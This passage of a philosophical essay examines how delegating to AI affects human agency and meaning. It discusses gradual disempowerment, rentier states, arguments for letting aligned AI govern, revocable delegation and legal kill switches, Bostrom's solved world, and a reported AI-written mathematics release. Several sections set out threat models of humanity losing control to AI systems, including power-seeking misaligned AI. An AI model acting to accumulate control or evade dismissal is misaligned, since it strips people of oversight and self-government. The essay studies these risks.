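Defenders of AI assistants can argue that delegation often increases agency. Nobody can decide everything, and people who hand over tasks that bore them have more time for what they care about. If Nora lets an assistant book the hall for her choir, she may get worse at booking halls, but she gains an evening to choose the music. Contractor and Reyes found something similar on a small scale. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information, and they enjoyed the work more.

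Usage data also support this reply, since far more of Claude's conversations concern software than relationships. People who already have a skill may risk less by using an assistant. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which a drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did unaided, but not the work of junior ones.

The juniors' case suggests that the reply may not apply to people who never learned the skill. Someone who stops doing fractions at forty can probably relearn them, but Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters them may be unable to go on to algebra. She would not have given up one option for another she preferred, because she would never have been able to compare them.

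The reply also assumes that people who take personal advice from an assistant end up better off. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained use, and neither found discernible long-term benefits to psychosocial health or well-being. So assistants may improve even narrow welfare less than users' approval suggests.

It also matters what people delegate. Nora can hand over the bookings, accounts and reminders and still run her choir. But she might also ask the assistant which singers to drop, what the choir should sing and whether to keep it going, and accept every answer. She would then have free evenings but be out of practice at deciding how to use them.

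## A prosperous humanity that no longer governs itself

A whole society could hand over its decisions in the same piecemeal way. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI rebelling or even seeking power. Companies, governments and individuals would replace people with AI wherever it did a job better, until the economy, the state and the culture no longer depended on people.

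### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think that two things lead today's institutions to give people roughly what they want. People influence institutions on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly. We easily overlook this dependence because we have never seen a society without it. AI could weaken it in at least four ways.

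Employers need workers and therefore have to pay them. Workers can strike, and their spending influences what other firms make. If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, along with their power to strike and much of their influence as customers.

A government funded by taxes on workers has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated, but it would have much less reason to listen to them if its taxes came from AI profits instead. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that ordinary people had almost no control over their governments until around the Industrial Revolution. He thinks they gained it because of competition between nations, not moral enlightenment. If he is right, democracy might not survive once a country could compete without its citizens.

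Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the paper's conclusion but thinks this need matters more than taxes. Americans who pay no income tax, for example, can still vote. He thinks people have influence because they could, for example, rebel or stop working if a government ignored them. Even dictators have had to keep people alive and able to produce and fight.

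Finally, ideas and customs have depended on people to notice and adopt them. A custom that left its followers too weak to work tended to die out with them. If AI systems produced most of the news, songs and arguments, ideas that were bad for people could spread without that check. Tom Davidson, one of the paper's main critics, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

A loss in one area can then cause losses in the others. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit persuading politicians and the public to let them replace more. A government that uses AI to shape opinion makes it harder for citizens to organise against those firms. Anyone who holds back risks losing to a competitor who doesn't. Mowshowitz thinks this depends on the paper's unstated assumption that AI systems acting on their own will beat those that wait for a human's approval.

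*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity as our collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine our future, which is close to collective self-direction. We could lose this capacity through a long series of small delegations, many of them rational.

The argument assumes that institutions serve people fairly well now. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if this assumption is wrong, everything based on it needs to be reconsidered. Mowshowitz agrees that institutions often serve people terribly, but thinks modern societies produce so much that people manage anyway. This makes the starting point worse than the argument assumes, but the worry remains, because a bad government that needs its people can still stop needing them.

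### A hypothetical government that needs fewer workers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from people's work. Its citizens want a health service that costs 10 units, but the government would prefer to spend the money on something else. If it refuses, a quarter of the workers will strike for a year, and it will lose 20 units of revenue. It will also have a one-in-five chance of losing office. If it values staying in office at 100 units, that risk is equivalent to losing another 20.

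Write *R* for total revenue, *s* for the share that comes from labour, *w* for the fraction of work that strikers withhold, *p* for the chance of losing office, *V* for the value of keeping it and *c* for the cost of the health service. A purely selfish government gives in when

(s × w × R) + (p × V) > c.

Now suppose that AI doubles revenue to 200 units, of which labour supplies only 10. Labour's share has fallen from 80% to 5%, and the same strike costs the government only 2.5 units. Later the government also uses AI to sway voters and break up protests, which cuts its chance of losing office to one in fifty.

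| | Cost of the strike | Cost of the risk to office | Total cost of refusing | Cost of the health service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| After AI replaces most workers | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 10 |
| After AI also weakens votes and protest | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 |

The citizens' bargaining power falls by almost nine-tenths, although the government can now afford the health service twice as easily. In the second row, they still get the health service because elections protect them even when their work no longer matters. A fall in labour's share of revenue is therefore not enough by itself to take the service away. The argument holds only if the citizens' losses spread from the economy to politics.

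The example also leaves out goodwill. A government that wanted its citizens to be healthy would pay for the service without pressure, and in a very rich society it could do so at little cost.

### Two reasons to fear the loss of power

The paper could support the conclusion that comfort will not last once people lose power, because nobody will have a strong enough reason to maintain it. It could also support the conclusion that losing power is bad even if the comfort lasts.

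Kulveit and colleagues argue for the first conclusion. People need substantial resources to flourish, and once they have permanently lost influence, more competitive systems could take those resources for other uses. They think this could plausibly end in human extinction. They mostly assume the second conclusion. Their summary describes people who can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", adds that such people might eventually be unable even to feed themselves, and then calls "such an outcome" an existential catastrophe. Few people will disagree if the outcome they mean is starvation, but if they mean the loss of influence, they need to give a reason, because they judge institutions by whether they satisfy human preferences, and comfortable people might be satisfied.

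That reason would have to be a version of either the constitutive claim or the independent claim about agency. But even a hedonist can worry about the first conclusion.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, more clearly distinguish human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation from permanent disempowerment, in which people might remain numerous and materially prosperous but lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. To count as permanent disempowerment, the loss must leave people with no realistic way of regaining their influence and drastically reduce what humanity could become, so more automation alone does not qualify. They acknowledge that this involves a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter.

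They also explain why a study of disasters could miss this outcome. If *E* is a permanent existential loss and *C* is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

A prosperous humanity that gradually lost control would belong in the last term, which Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate. Anyone who estimates only the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of failing to recover from it implicitly sets that term to zero.

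### States that live on oil and diamonds

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their income from natural resources and need relatively little of their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a state living on taxes from AI would similarly lose its incentive to look after its people. It claims that this has happened in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are therefore evidence against the argument.

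Equatorial Guinea fits the argument well. After it began exporting large amounts of oil in the 1990s, its average income rose to one of the highest in Africa, but much of the population stayed poor. President Teodoro Obiang, who had seized power in 1979, kept it throughout the boom. Venezuela is a more mixed case. Millions of people left after its economy collapsed in the 2010s, but the country had earlier held competitive elections for four decades while depending largely on oil.

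Kuwait is closer to the comfortable world we are considering. The state employs most working citizens, charges them no income tax and gives them free schooling and health care. In 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. Kuwaitis lost much of their say in government, but the state continued to provide for them.

The people of Norway and Botswana have kept a good deal of both comfort and power. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969. It has saved much of the oil money in a national fund, and it still taxes its workers heavily. Botswana has depended on diamonds for most of its independent history, and it grew from one of the world's poorest countries into a middle-income one. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence.

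Researchers who compare many countries also disagree about whether resource wealth weakens democracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that states that export more oil tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on resources. Perhaps the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter most. This would be fairly good news for today's democracies, which would enter an AI economy with institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's.

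But rulers of rentier states still need human soldiers, police officers and officials, and they still fear revolt. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced roughly $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. If Gulf rulers keep people comfortable partly to prevent unrest, their example shows that people with little power can live comfortably, but not that people with no power can. Rulers with an AI that could keep order without human help might no longer need to keep people comfortable.

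The Gulf states also complicate the claim that people have power when others need their work. Migrants do most private-sector work there, but they have far less protection than citizens because employers can replace them and governments can deport them. Overall, these states suggest that losing economic leverage makes people's comfort less secure, but not that it makes poverty inevitable.

### Comfort that depends on goodwill

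*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that human comfort could last even if humans had no leverage at all. If superintelligent AI systems controlled almost everything and cared about humanity only slightly, that slight concern might be enough for them to keep people alive and happy, because doing so would take a tiny fraction of their resources. The paper compares this to humans discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us would not want it to die out if we could preserve it safely and with very little effort.

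Superintelligent AI systems would also have no use for human labour, which may be reassuring because they would gain nothing by exploiting us. Farmers treat chickens badly because they want eggs and meat, and conquerors have enslaved people for their work.

One reader replied that this balance is very fragile, because humanity would die out if the AI systems valued people slightly less than other uses of the same resources, and the systems might share power if they valued people somewhat more. Another compared leaving the Earth enough sunlight to a billionaire giving you a couple of dollars, which would be trivial for him but which he hasn't done. A third answered that people do spend some money on endangered species, and that a similar share of a superintelligence's resources would be plenty for us.

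Comfort might last indefinitely if an AI had a stable concern for people. But if that concern faded and things started to go wrong, people could respond only if they still had power. This is a strong instrumental argument for keeping power, even for someone who thinks the comfortable outcome is the most likely.

### Power that passes to a few people

Davidson doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they failed to pursue what the people they served wanted. He argues that even if nobody earned wages, some people would own the companies, land and AI systems and receive the income from them. AI advisers could invest that income for them, and the state could tax any money AI systems earned. Since people would do the spending, they would also keep a great deal of influence over culture.

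A reply apparently by Kulveit points out that property and welfare payments depend on a state that enforces them. Another defender of the paper adds that people who can work can still earn a living if they lose their savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing else. In an economy without wages, everyone would be in her position.

Another warning in the first reply is that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power so peacefully, since Charles I fought a war against Parliament and was executed. That is a fair point against the example, though later monarchs gave up most of their remaining powers without a war.

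Davidson also asks how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies could lose control, since they are few, would have truthful AI advisers, and would have every reason to cooperate if they saw that they were about to lose power. His critics reply that leaders often serve the organisations they supposedly run, and that some might accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and left an AI unconstrained after that. Davidson found his own attempt at the strongest case for the paper more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks the danger is less pressing than AI systems that seek power or people who use them to stage a coup.

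If he is right, power would pass to a small number of people, as he expects. That would matter a great deal to those few, and it might matter to everyone else if human rulers were kinder or crueller than machines. But the rest of humanity would no longer govern itself, whether its rulers were people or machines.

Ordinary people might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against changes they feared. The fear of losing control might start a major conflict long before AI replaced most workers. Davidson similarly thinks that people have time to understand and correct a problem that develops gradually.

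This makes a smooth decline less likely, but to resist, people would need some of the same powers they would be losing. A general strike would work much better under the conditions in the first row of the table than under those in the last, so resistance is more likely to succeed if it starts while people's work still matters.

### Letting aligned AI decide

Davidson's most basic objection is that handing over decisions may be good. He calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. An aligned AI could handle complex problems much better, so refusing to give it control might be a grave mistake. If it did what people really wanted, their effective power in Sen's sense might even increase.

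We should take the case for letting an AI govern seriously. Governments start disastrous wars and ignore warnings about epidemics, and the people who suffer often had no part in the decision. If an AI could reliably prevent such things, someone who insisted on human control would be asking other people to suffer, and possibly die, to preserve it.

Kulveit apparently replies by asking whom the government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the state as an institution, elected politicians might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president, the country would be moving from a republic towards a personal dictatorship. Davidson answers that politicians could foresee the problem and change the AI's goals, and that an AI loyal to the state should pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. That reasonably answers the fear of neglect, but it leaves open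 who would decide what those aims should be.

The comparison with a ten-year-old is also weaker than it seems, because parents' authority ends when the child grows up. The earlier objections to kind masters and to assistants that overrule adults for their own good apply here too.

Davidson's case therefore seems strong for letting a good AI make a great many decisions, and weaker for giving up the ability to take them back. But people who keep that ability might panic and dismiss a good system just when they need it most. Someone who values self-government in itself has to accept some risk of this, though it would be unreasonable to accept an unlimited amount.

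### A flourishing civilisation of machines

Some people defend human disempowerment by counting what would be good for AI systems as well. If AI systems can have experiences and interests, a civilisation of them might contain more happiness, knowledge and achievement than ours ever has. The aristocracy lost much of its power after the Industrial Revolution, but most other people gained, and many aristocrats went on living very well. Perhaps humanity could lose power in the same way, protected by law and living on its property, while the world improved.

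This argument depends on whether the AI systems could benefit, which nobody knows. Davidson imagines people who let AI systems use more and more of the economy for projects the people consider worthless, and who excuse this by asking who they are to judge. If the systems had no experiences or interests, the resources people gave up might benefit nobody.

The comparison with aristocrats is also incomplete, because aristocrats who lost their privileges could still vote and stand for office like anyone else. Humans with no share in governing would be more like a class that had lost the vote. Their property would depend on laws that other minds made and enforced, and it is hard to see what would stop those minds from changing them. Mowshowitz allows that a planned handover to AI need not be a disaster, but he thinks it would be very hard to get right, and that our chances would be especially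 bad if we lost control by accident.

If the argument succeeds, it might show that the gains to others would outweigh humans' loss, but it doesn't show that humans would lose nothing. One could accept that the gains would outweigh the loss and still think it would be better to give both humans and AI systems a say.

### Choices within a small share

Disempowered people might still run their own lives. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* compares a superintelligence to the laws of physics, which carry out everything we do but leave our decisions ours. An AI could likewise foresee what a person will do, or carry it out for her, without removing her influence over it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence could adopt not coercing weaker minds as one of its aims, and could leave people some problems to solve themselves.

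This seems right about individual agency. Nora could still run her choir if a superintelligence protected the planet. But people could not decide, even together, to use more than humanity's share of resources or to change the terms on which they received it. Like the rules Yudkowsky proposed, these limits differ from gravity because somebody chose them.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats humanity's small share of the reachable universe as the main loss. A civilisation starting from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, and disempowered humans would get almost none of them. They also could not grow into minds as powerful as those in charge. People who care mostly about their families, work and friends may not mind losing the galaxies, but they might mind that their descendants could never renegotiate the arrangement.

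### Delegation that people can take back

Almost everyone accepts some delegation, so much depends on whether people can reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation need not amount to disempowerment while humans keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. If a country let AI run most of its government for a year but could easily cancel the arrangement, its people would have little influence that year but would probably regain it. If another country still made most decisions itself but closed down every alternative to the systems it was starting to rely on, its people would have more influence now but a greater risk of losing it permanently.

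Before a country lets an AI system set its hospitals' budgets, its parliament should say exactly what it is handing over. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that when AI agents act inside people's online accounts, their permission should be explicit, specific to a task and revocable, and users should be able to dismiss the agent without closing the account. By the same standard, the AI system would control hospital budgets but not choose its own auditors, and parliament could dismiss it without closing the hospitals.

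The dismissal also has to cover any other AI agents the system has put to work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a legal "kill switch" that cancels an agent's credentials and those of every sub-agent whose authority came from it. This doesn't depend wholly on the AI's cooperation, because banks and suppliers who follow the rules would refuse to deal with an agent without valid credentials. It would do much less against an agent that could get what it needed from people who ignored the rules. It also wouldn't help if dismissing the system would cause so much economic damage that nobody dared to do it.

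So the hospitals would need a working replacement, such as trained staff or a second system from another supplier. Parliament could credibly threaten to switch if it would take a week, but the legal right to do so would give it little power if switching meant five years of chaos. The country could test the replacement by running one region's hospitals without the system for a month each year, though this would cost money and probably lead to some worse decisions.

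Somebody outside the system would also have to be able to tell when it was doing badly. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that institutions lose some of their ability to judge each time they bypass people. Citizens could keep their votes but eventually lack the expertise and standing to challenge anything. As with individual skills, the drills might help preserve that expertise by giving the staff real decisions to make.

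Competition makes all of this harder. Mowshowitz asks what good human oversight does if the overseers know they can't decide well and expect to lose their jobs if they argue with the AI or slow it down. A country that paid for drills and spare staff might also fall behind one that didn't. This is less of a problem for hospitals than for armies or export industries, where rivals can quickly exploit a small disadvantage. In those fields, countries would probably need to agree on common limits. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, rules requiring human oversight of important decisions, and AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

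Parliament would also need someone to enforce its decision. If AI systems also ran the police and the army, a vote to dismiss them would work only if they agreed to go. A cautious country would hand over those jobs last, if at all.

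## Bostrom's solved world, where no human effort is needed

Suppose that a country hands over its work to reliable machines, everyone shares in the gains, and the people could take back control within a week if they wanted to. They would still have to decide how to spend their days when a machine could do anything useful better than they could. In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024), who devised the reversal test with Ord, asks what would give life a point in such a "solved world". He is better known for warning that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity, but here he assumes that people develop it safely and use it well.

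Bostrom assumes that machines do all useful work better than people, so no practical purpose requires human effort, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". He also assumes that human nature becomes fully malleable, so technology can directly supply what people now have to work for. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives two of Bostrom's examples. Nanobots could get your body fit while you slept, and an AI could edit your brain to add a skill you had never studied. Technology could supply moods in the same way. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines a walk in the woods on which you feel the joy of your first child's birth together with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity.

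### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and thinks it is the easier problem, since many people already live without a job. Bayesian Investor (2024) highlights his examples of children and retired people, whom nobody regards as failures for not working, and The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* adds aristocrats, bohemians, monks and athletes. John Maynard Keynes was more worried, and wrote that nobody could look forward to an age of leisure "without a dread", because people had spent too long learning to strive and not to enjoy. Bostrom's remedy is a culture that teaches people to enjoy things like art, sport, nature and conversation. That seems a reasonable hope, although most retired people worked for decades first.

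Under "deep redundancy", leisure and self-improvement lose their practical point too. Suppose Nora decides to learn the piano. Under shallow redundancy, nobody would pay her to play, but she would still have to practise if she wanted to be able to play. People still take lessons, even though recordings have been better than most amateurs for a century. Under deep redundancy, she could wake up tomorrow with the skill, the finger strength and even the satisfaction that follows years of work, so the only reason left to practise would be the practice itself. If she hates scales, she is better off. But she may want to have earned the skill, and a machine could only give her a false memory of having done so.

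Deep redundancy, which would remove people's reasons to practise skills, may also come long after machines take their jobs. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom explains that to download a skill into someone's brain, a machine would have to read perhaps trillions of synapses, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging what is already there. He thinks this would take a mature superintelligence.

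Raising a child is a harder case than Nora's piano practice, because it affects somebody else. Shallow redundancy would probably be good for parents, who would have more time at home. Under deep redundancy, a robot would be better than a parent at changing nappies, teaching and giving comfort. A parent who insisted on doing these things herself might be giving her child worse care to preserve her own sense of purpose.

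Bostrom answers in the interview that continuing a relationship between two particular people has value. A robot might replace a mother so perfectly that nobody noticed, but the child would still have lost her mother, and anyone who cares about truth in relationships should mind. This is a good reason for the mother to stay in her child's life, but not to do every task herself, since parents who employ a nanny are still parents. Calum Chace adds that parenting could not fill enough of a very long life to be its purpose.

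### Five lines of defence

According to The Independent, Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility, the first of which is pleasure. Even if the other defences fail, people in a solved world can feel wonderful all the time, so narrow welfare is secure. Technology could also supply the *feeling* of meaning, since some people already say a drug trip was the most meaningful experience of their lives. But Taylor's Sisyphus has that feeling about rolling his stone, and Wolf would say his life still lacks meaning.

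The second defence is what Bostrom calls the texture of experience. People could take pleasure in things that deserve it, such as great novels or quantum physics, and with better minds they could appreciate far more of them. This adds to broad welfare if knowledge and the appreciation of beauty belong on the objective list. It is less clear whether it adds meaning. Hammerton explains that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which redundant people can't do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, and would have better opportunities to do so than we have now, and he asks why that isn't enough.

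Wolf's account falls somewhere between the two. She thinks honouring a valuable thing can be enough for meaning, so a person who spent years getting to know *Middlemarch* would probably qualify, while someone who had asked a machine to install the right reactions probably would not. New insights may also run out eventually. Bostrom's consolation, which is more reassuring about pleasure than about meaning, is that simpler pleasures renew themselves, so your 162,330th cup of tea, on your two-hundredth birthday, may be as valuable as one you drank a century earlier.

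Bostrom's third defence is activity that people do for its own sake, such as singing or walking by the sea. This restores some agency, because people form an aim and carry it out, and it can restore meaning if the activity is worthwhile. However, people often do things partly for the results without noticing. Chace lists gardening and collecting antiques among the pastimes that would feel pointless under deep redundancy. A collector may think she loves browsing for its own sake, but she might stop if a machine could deliver any antique chair she wanted within a minute.

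The fourth is artificial purpose, where people adopt a goal to have something to strive for. Nobody needs to climb Mount Everest, but many people find meaning in trying, and an AI could design challenges to suit everyone. This restores effort and skill. The main dispute between those who think a life of games would be enough and those who don't is whether artificial purpose also restores meaning.

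The last defence is social and cultural ties, which seem to matter most for Wolf's kind of meaning. If your friend wants a scarf that you knitted yourself, no machine can supply it. Astral Codex Ten's examples are fasting on Yom Kippur and honouring a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. These purposes require people to act themselves, and people don't invent them to keep busy. Bostrom thinks a few jobs might survive for a similar reason, including those of priests, prostitutes and politicians.

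Astral Codex Ten finds another version of this defence gimmicky, in which one person pledges to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest, so that the second has a reason to climb it. The grandmother's wish is different because she had it anyway. But even the better examples are weaker if people can edit their own wishes. Your friend could adjust herself to be just as pleased with a machine-made scarf, and then you would have less reason to knit. The defence works only if people keep such wishes, and they would need some reason to keep them other than giving one another something to do.

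Bostrom also argues that a solved world might be rich enough in other ways to make up for any lack of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these other goods against meaning. This omission is serious because nearly everyone agrees that the pleasures would be enormous, and the disagreement is about how much they should count.

### The achievement gap

People who lost their purpose in this way would also lose opportunities to achieve things. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that this is already beginning to happen at work. Others had written about "responsibility gaps", in which a machine causes harm and nobody is properly to blame. Danaher and Nyholm describe the reverse, in which something good happens and nobody can properly take credit. They think, roughly, that an achievement is greater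 if the result is valuable, if it took effort, and if it came from the person's own skill rather than luck.

A radiologist who used to find tumours might now approve the ones that a machine finds. More patients survive, but her skill has little to do with the improvement. Danaher and Nyholm think this matters because achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful. The change may still be worth accepting. Many jobs never offered much achievement, and hardly any patient would want a worse diagnosis so that a doctor could feel proud, but neither point shows that the radiologist has lost nothing.

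The radiologist's position also differs from Nora's, because the machine actually does the radiologist's work, whereas Nora could refuse the brain editing and learn the piano herself. Does it spoil Nora's achievement that she could have had the skill without effort? An achievement doesn't seem to be spoiled just because the result would have come about anyway. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, so Europe would have had it even if one of them hadn't, and both still achieved something remarkable. But neither could have got calculus just by asking for it. Nora knows that she is taking a slow route when a quick one is available, and on one well-known definition that means she is playing a game.

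### Suits and Danaher on a life of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid carrying it there by hand, because without them she couldn't play golf.

Suits used the definition to argue that games are what people would have left to do in utopia. His argument runs roughly like this:

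1. In utopia, people can have anything they need at once, including houses and scientific knowledge.
2. So nobody has to do anything merely as a means to something else.
3. Someone there might still build a house by hand, or investigate a question whose answer is on file.
4. She would be choosing a less efficient means for the sake of the activity it makes possible, which is what playing a game is.
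5. So the carpentry and science that remained would be games.

Suits went further and claimed that game-playing would be the whole of a utopian life, because utopia would leave no place for things like morality and art. This is much less convincing. Games might be the only striving left, but Bostrom's utopians would have other things to do, such as talking with a friend all evening or listening to a quartet. These aren't games, because they don't involve choosing an inefficient means to a goal.

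Danaher defends a life of games in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He considers an alternative in which people merge with machines to keep up with them, but prefers what he calls a virtual utopia. By "virtual", he means that people pursue goals with fairly trivial stakes under rules they have accepted, with or without headsets. He thinks they could still master difficult skills, show courage or generosity, and make friends. They would no longer try to solve the world's great problems, but machines would be solving those better. Somebody would still have to make the large decisions outside the games, as the Minds do in the Culture.

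### Whether a chosen obstacle can replace a real need

Those who think a solved world can be good have a lot of evidence on their side. Obstacles are still real when people choose them. For example, a climber on Everest is actually cold and climbing, unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, and it doesn't bother her that a helicopter could take her up. Computers have played chess better than any human for about two decades, and millions of people still play. Most people's lives today don't transform the world either, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and we don't usually call them meaningless.

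Those who think a solved world can't be good may say that a need gives people a reason to carry on that doesn't depend on their own decision. A patient may die if the doctor goes home halfway through an operation, whereas a climber who goes home loses only something she decided to care about and could decide to stop caring about. Alkire's shelter volunteer wouldn't be satisfied by a game about finding beds for homeless people either. In a solved world, though, she has lost her purpose because everyone has a bed. She might miss that purpose, but she could hardly wish that people were homeless again.

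Games might have higher stakes in the zones without utopian technology that Bostrom briefly mentions, where nobody would rescue a climber who fell into a crevasse. Astral Codex Ten likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but asks what should happen if the dying climber changes her mind. Letting her call for help with a safe word would make the danger not quite real, but without one, people will die for the sake of a game. Even real danger would only make failure worse. It wouldn't make her climb useful to anyone, so someone who doesn't value hardship for itself has no reason to want it.

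The same review also raises the problem that machines might spoil the games. If a computer could work out from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift in two years, weightlifting competitions would have no suspense. This seems a problem mainly for spectators and champions. Most marathon runners already know they won't win, and many could predict their time quite accurately, but they still run.

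*The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a conversation about the future of mathematics, describes a more revealing case: chess tournaments in which each team consisted of a human and a computer. The computers soon became so strong that a human who overruled the computer's move usually made the team lose, and such tournaments are now rare. People still enjoy chess when computers are banned, but they mostly lost interest in the version in which the human was supposed to contribute and no longer did.

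So a chosen obstacle can probably replace much of what people get from using their skills, but it can't replace being useful. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who largely shares Suits's high opinion of games, thinks that achieving something difficult is good in itself, which makes a hard game well worth playing, but that the achievement is worth more when the goal is also good. On that view, a life of games in a solved world could be good, though not as good in this respect as a life spent curing malaria when people still had the disease.

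### Mathematicians and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have recently had to consider how much of their work would still be worth doing if machines could do it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of which an unreleased model produced. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

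Nobody yet knows how many of the results are right. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half of them without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that it revised fourteen more. The claimed results include a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who did this would get an "instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics.

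Others were angry. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, said in a statement that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University suggested that the release had wiped out some young mathematicians' whole research programmes.

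These young mathematicians have lost something that Nora hasn't, because a mathematician usually makes her career by proving what nobody has proved, while an amateur pianist can learn a sonata that thousands have played before her. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, compared using AI in this way to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it. The comparison is apt, except that others can still climb Everest after an airdrop, while nobody else can be the first to prove a theorem once a proof is published.

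Duminil-Copin was among 25 Fields medallists who signed a letter in September, after OpenAI said its model had solved a famous problem about the motion of fluids. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) quotes their central claim, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. For instance, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks a community of mathematicians may have to interpret what an AI produces, and that this need not be bad.

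In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the writer describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and could not understand it. Somebody has to check such papers, correct them and explain what they mean, so for now mathematicians are not redundant even in the shallow sense.

But this defence, like the medallists' letter, relies partly on the AI explaining itself badly. If understanding is the goal and proofs are only a means to it, an AI that explained everything clearly would serve that goal very well. Mathematicians who still objected would have to say that they wanted to reach the understanding themselves, or with one another. One mathematician quoted in the University of Edinburgh's coverage of a declaration on AI and mathematics seems to hold this view. This mathematician avoids AI because mathematical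 ideas, like children, need years of nurture, and would not hand over either.

Suits imagined utopians who couldn't bear to think that their lives were only games. They persuaded themselves that houses built by hand were better than the ones computers made, and that scientific problems solved long ago needed solving again. In the end they called the computers enemies of humanity and banned them. It would be unfair to accuse the Association for Human Mathematics of the same self-deception while so many of the machine's results are unchecked, but the accusation might become fair if the results were correct and clear.

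### Thinking when nobody needs the results

Koberda and Kontorovich ask what would be left in that case. They assume, for the sake of argument, that AI alone can solve anything that a human and an AI can solve together, and that it also explains its results better than any human. Neither believes this is true today. Kontorovich argues that people would still study mathematics even then:

1. People who are capable of deep, extended thought generally have richer lives, and not only in money.
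2. Studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to become capable of it.
3. Most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people.
4. So people will go on wanting mathematical training, and human experts to provide it.

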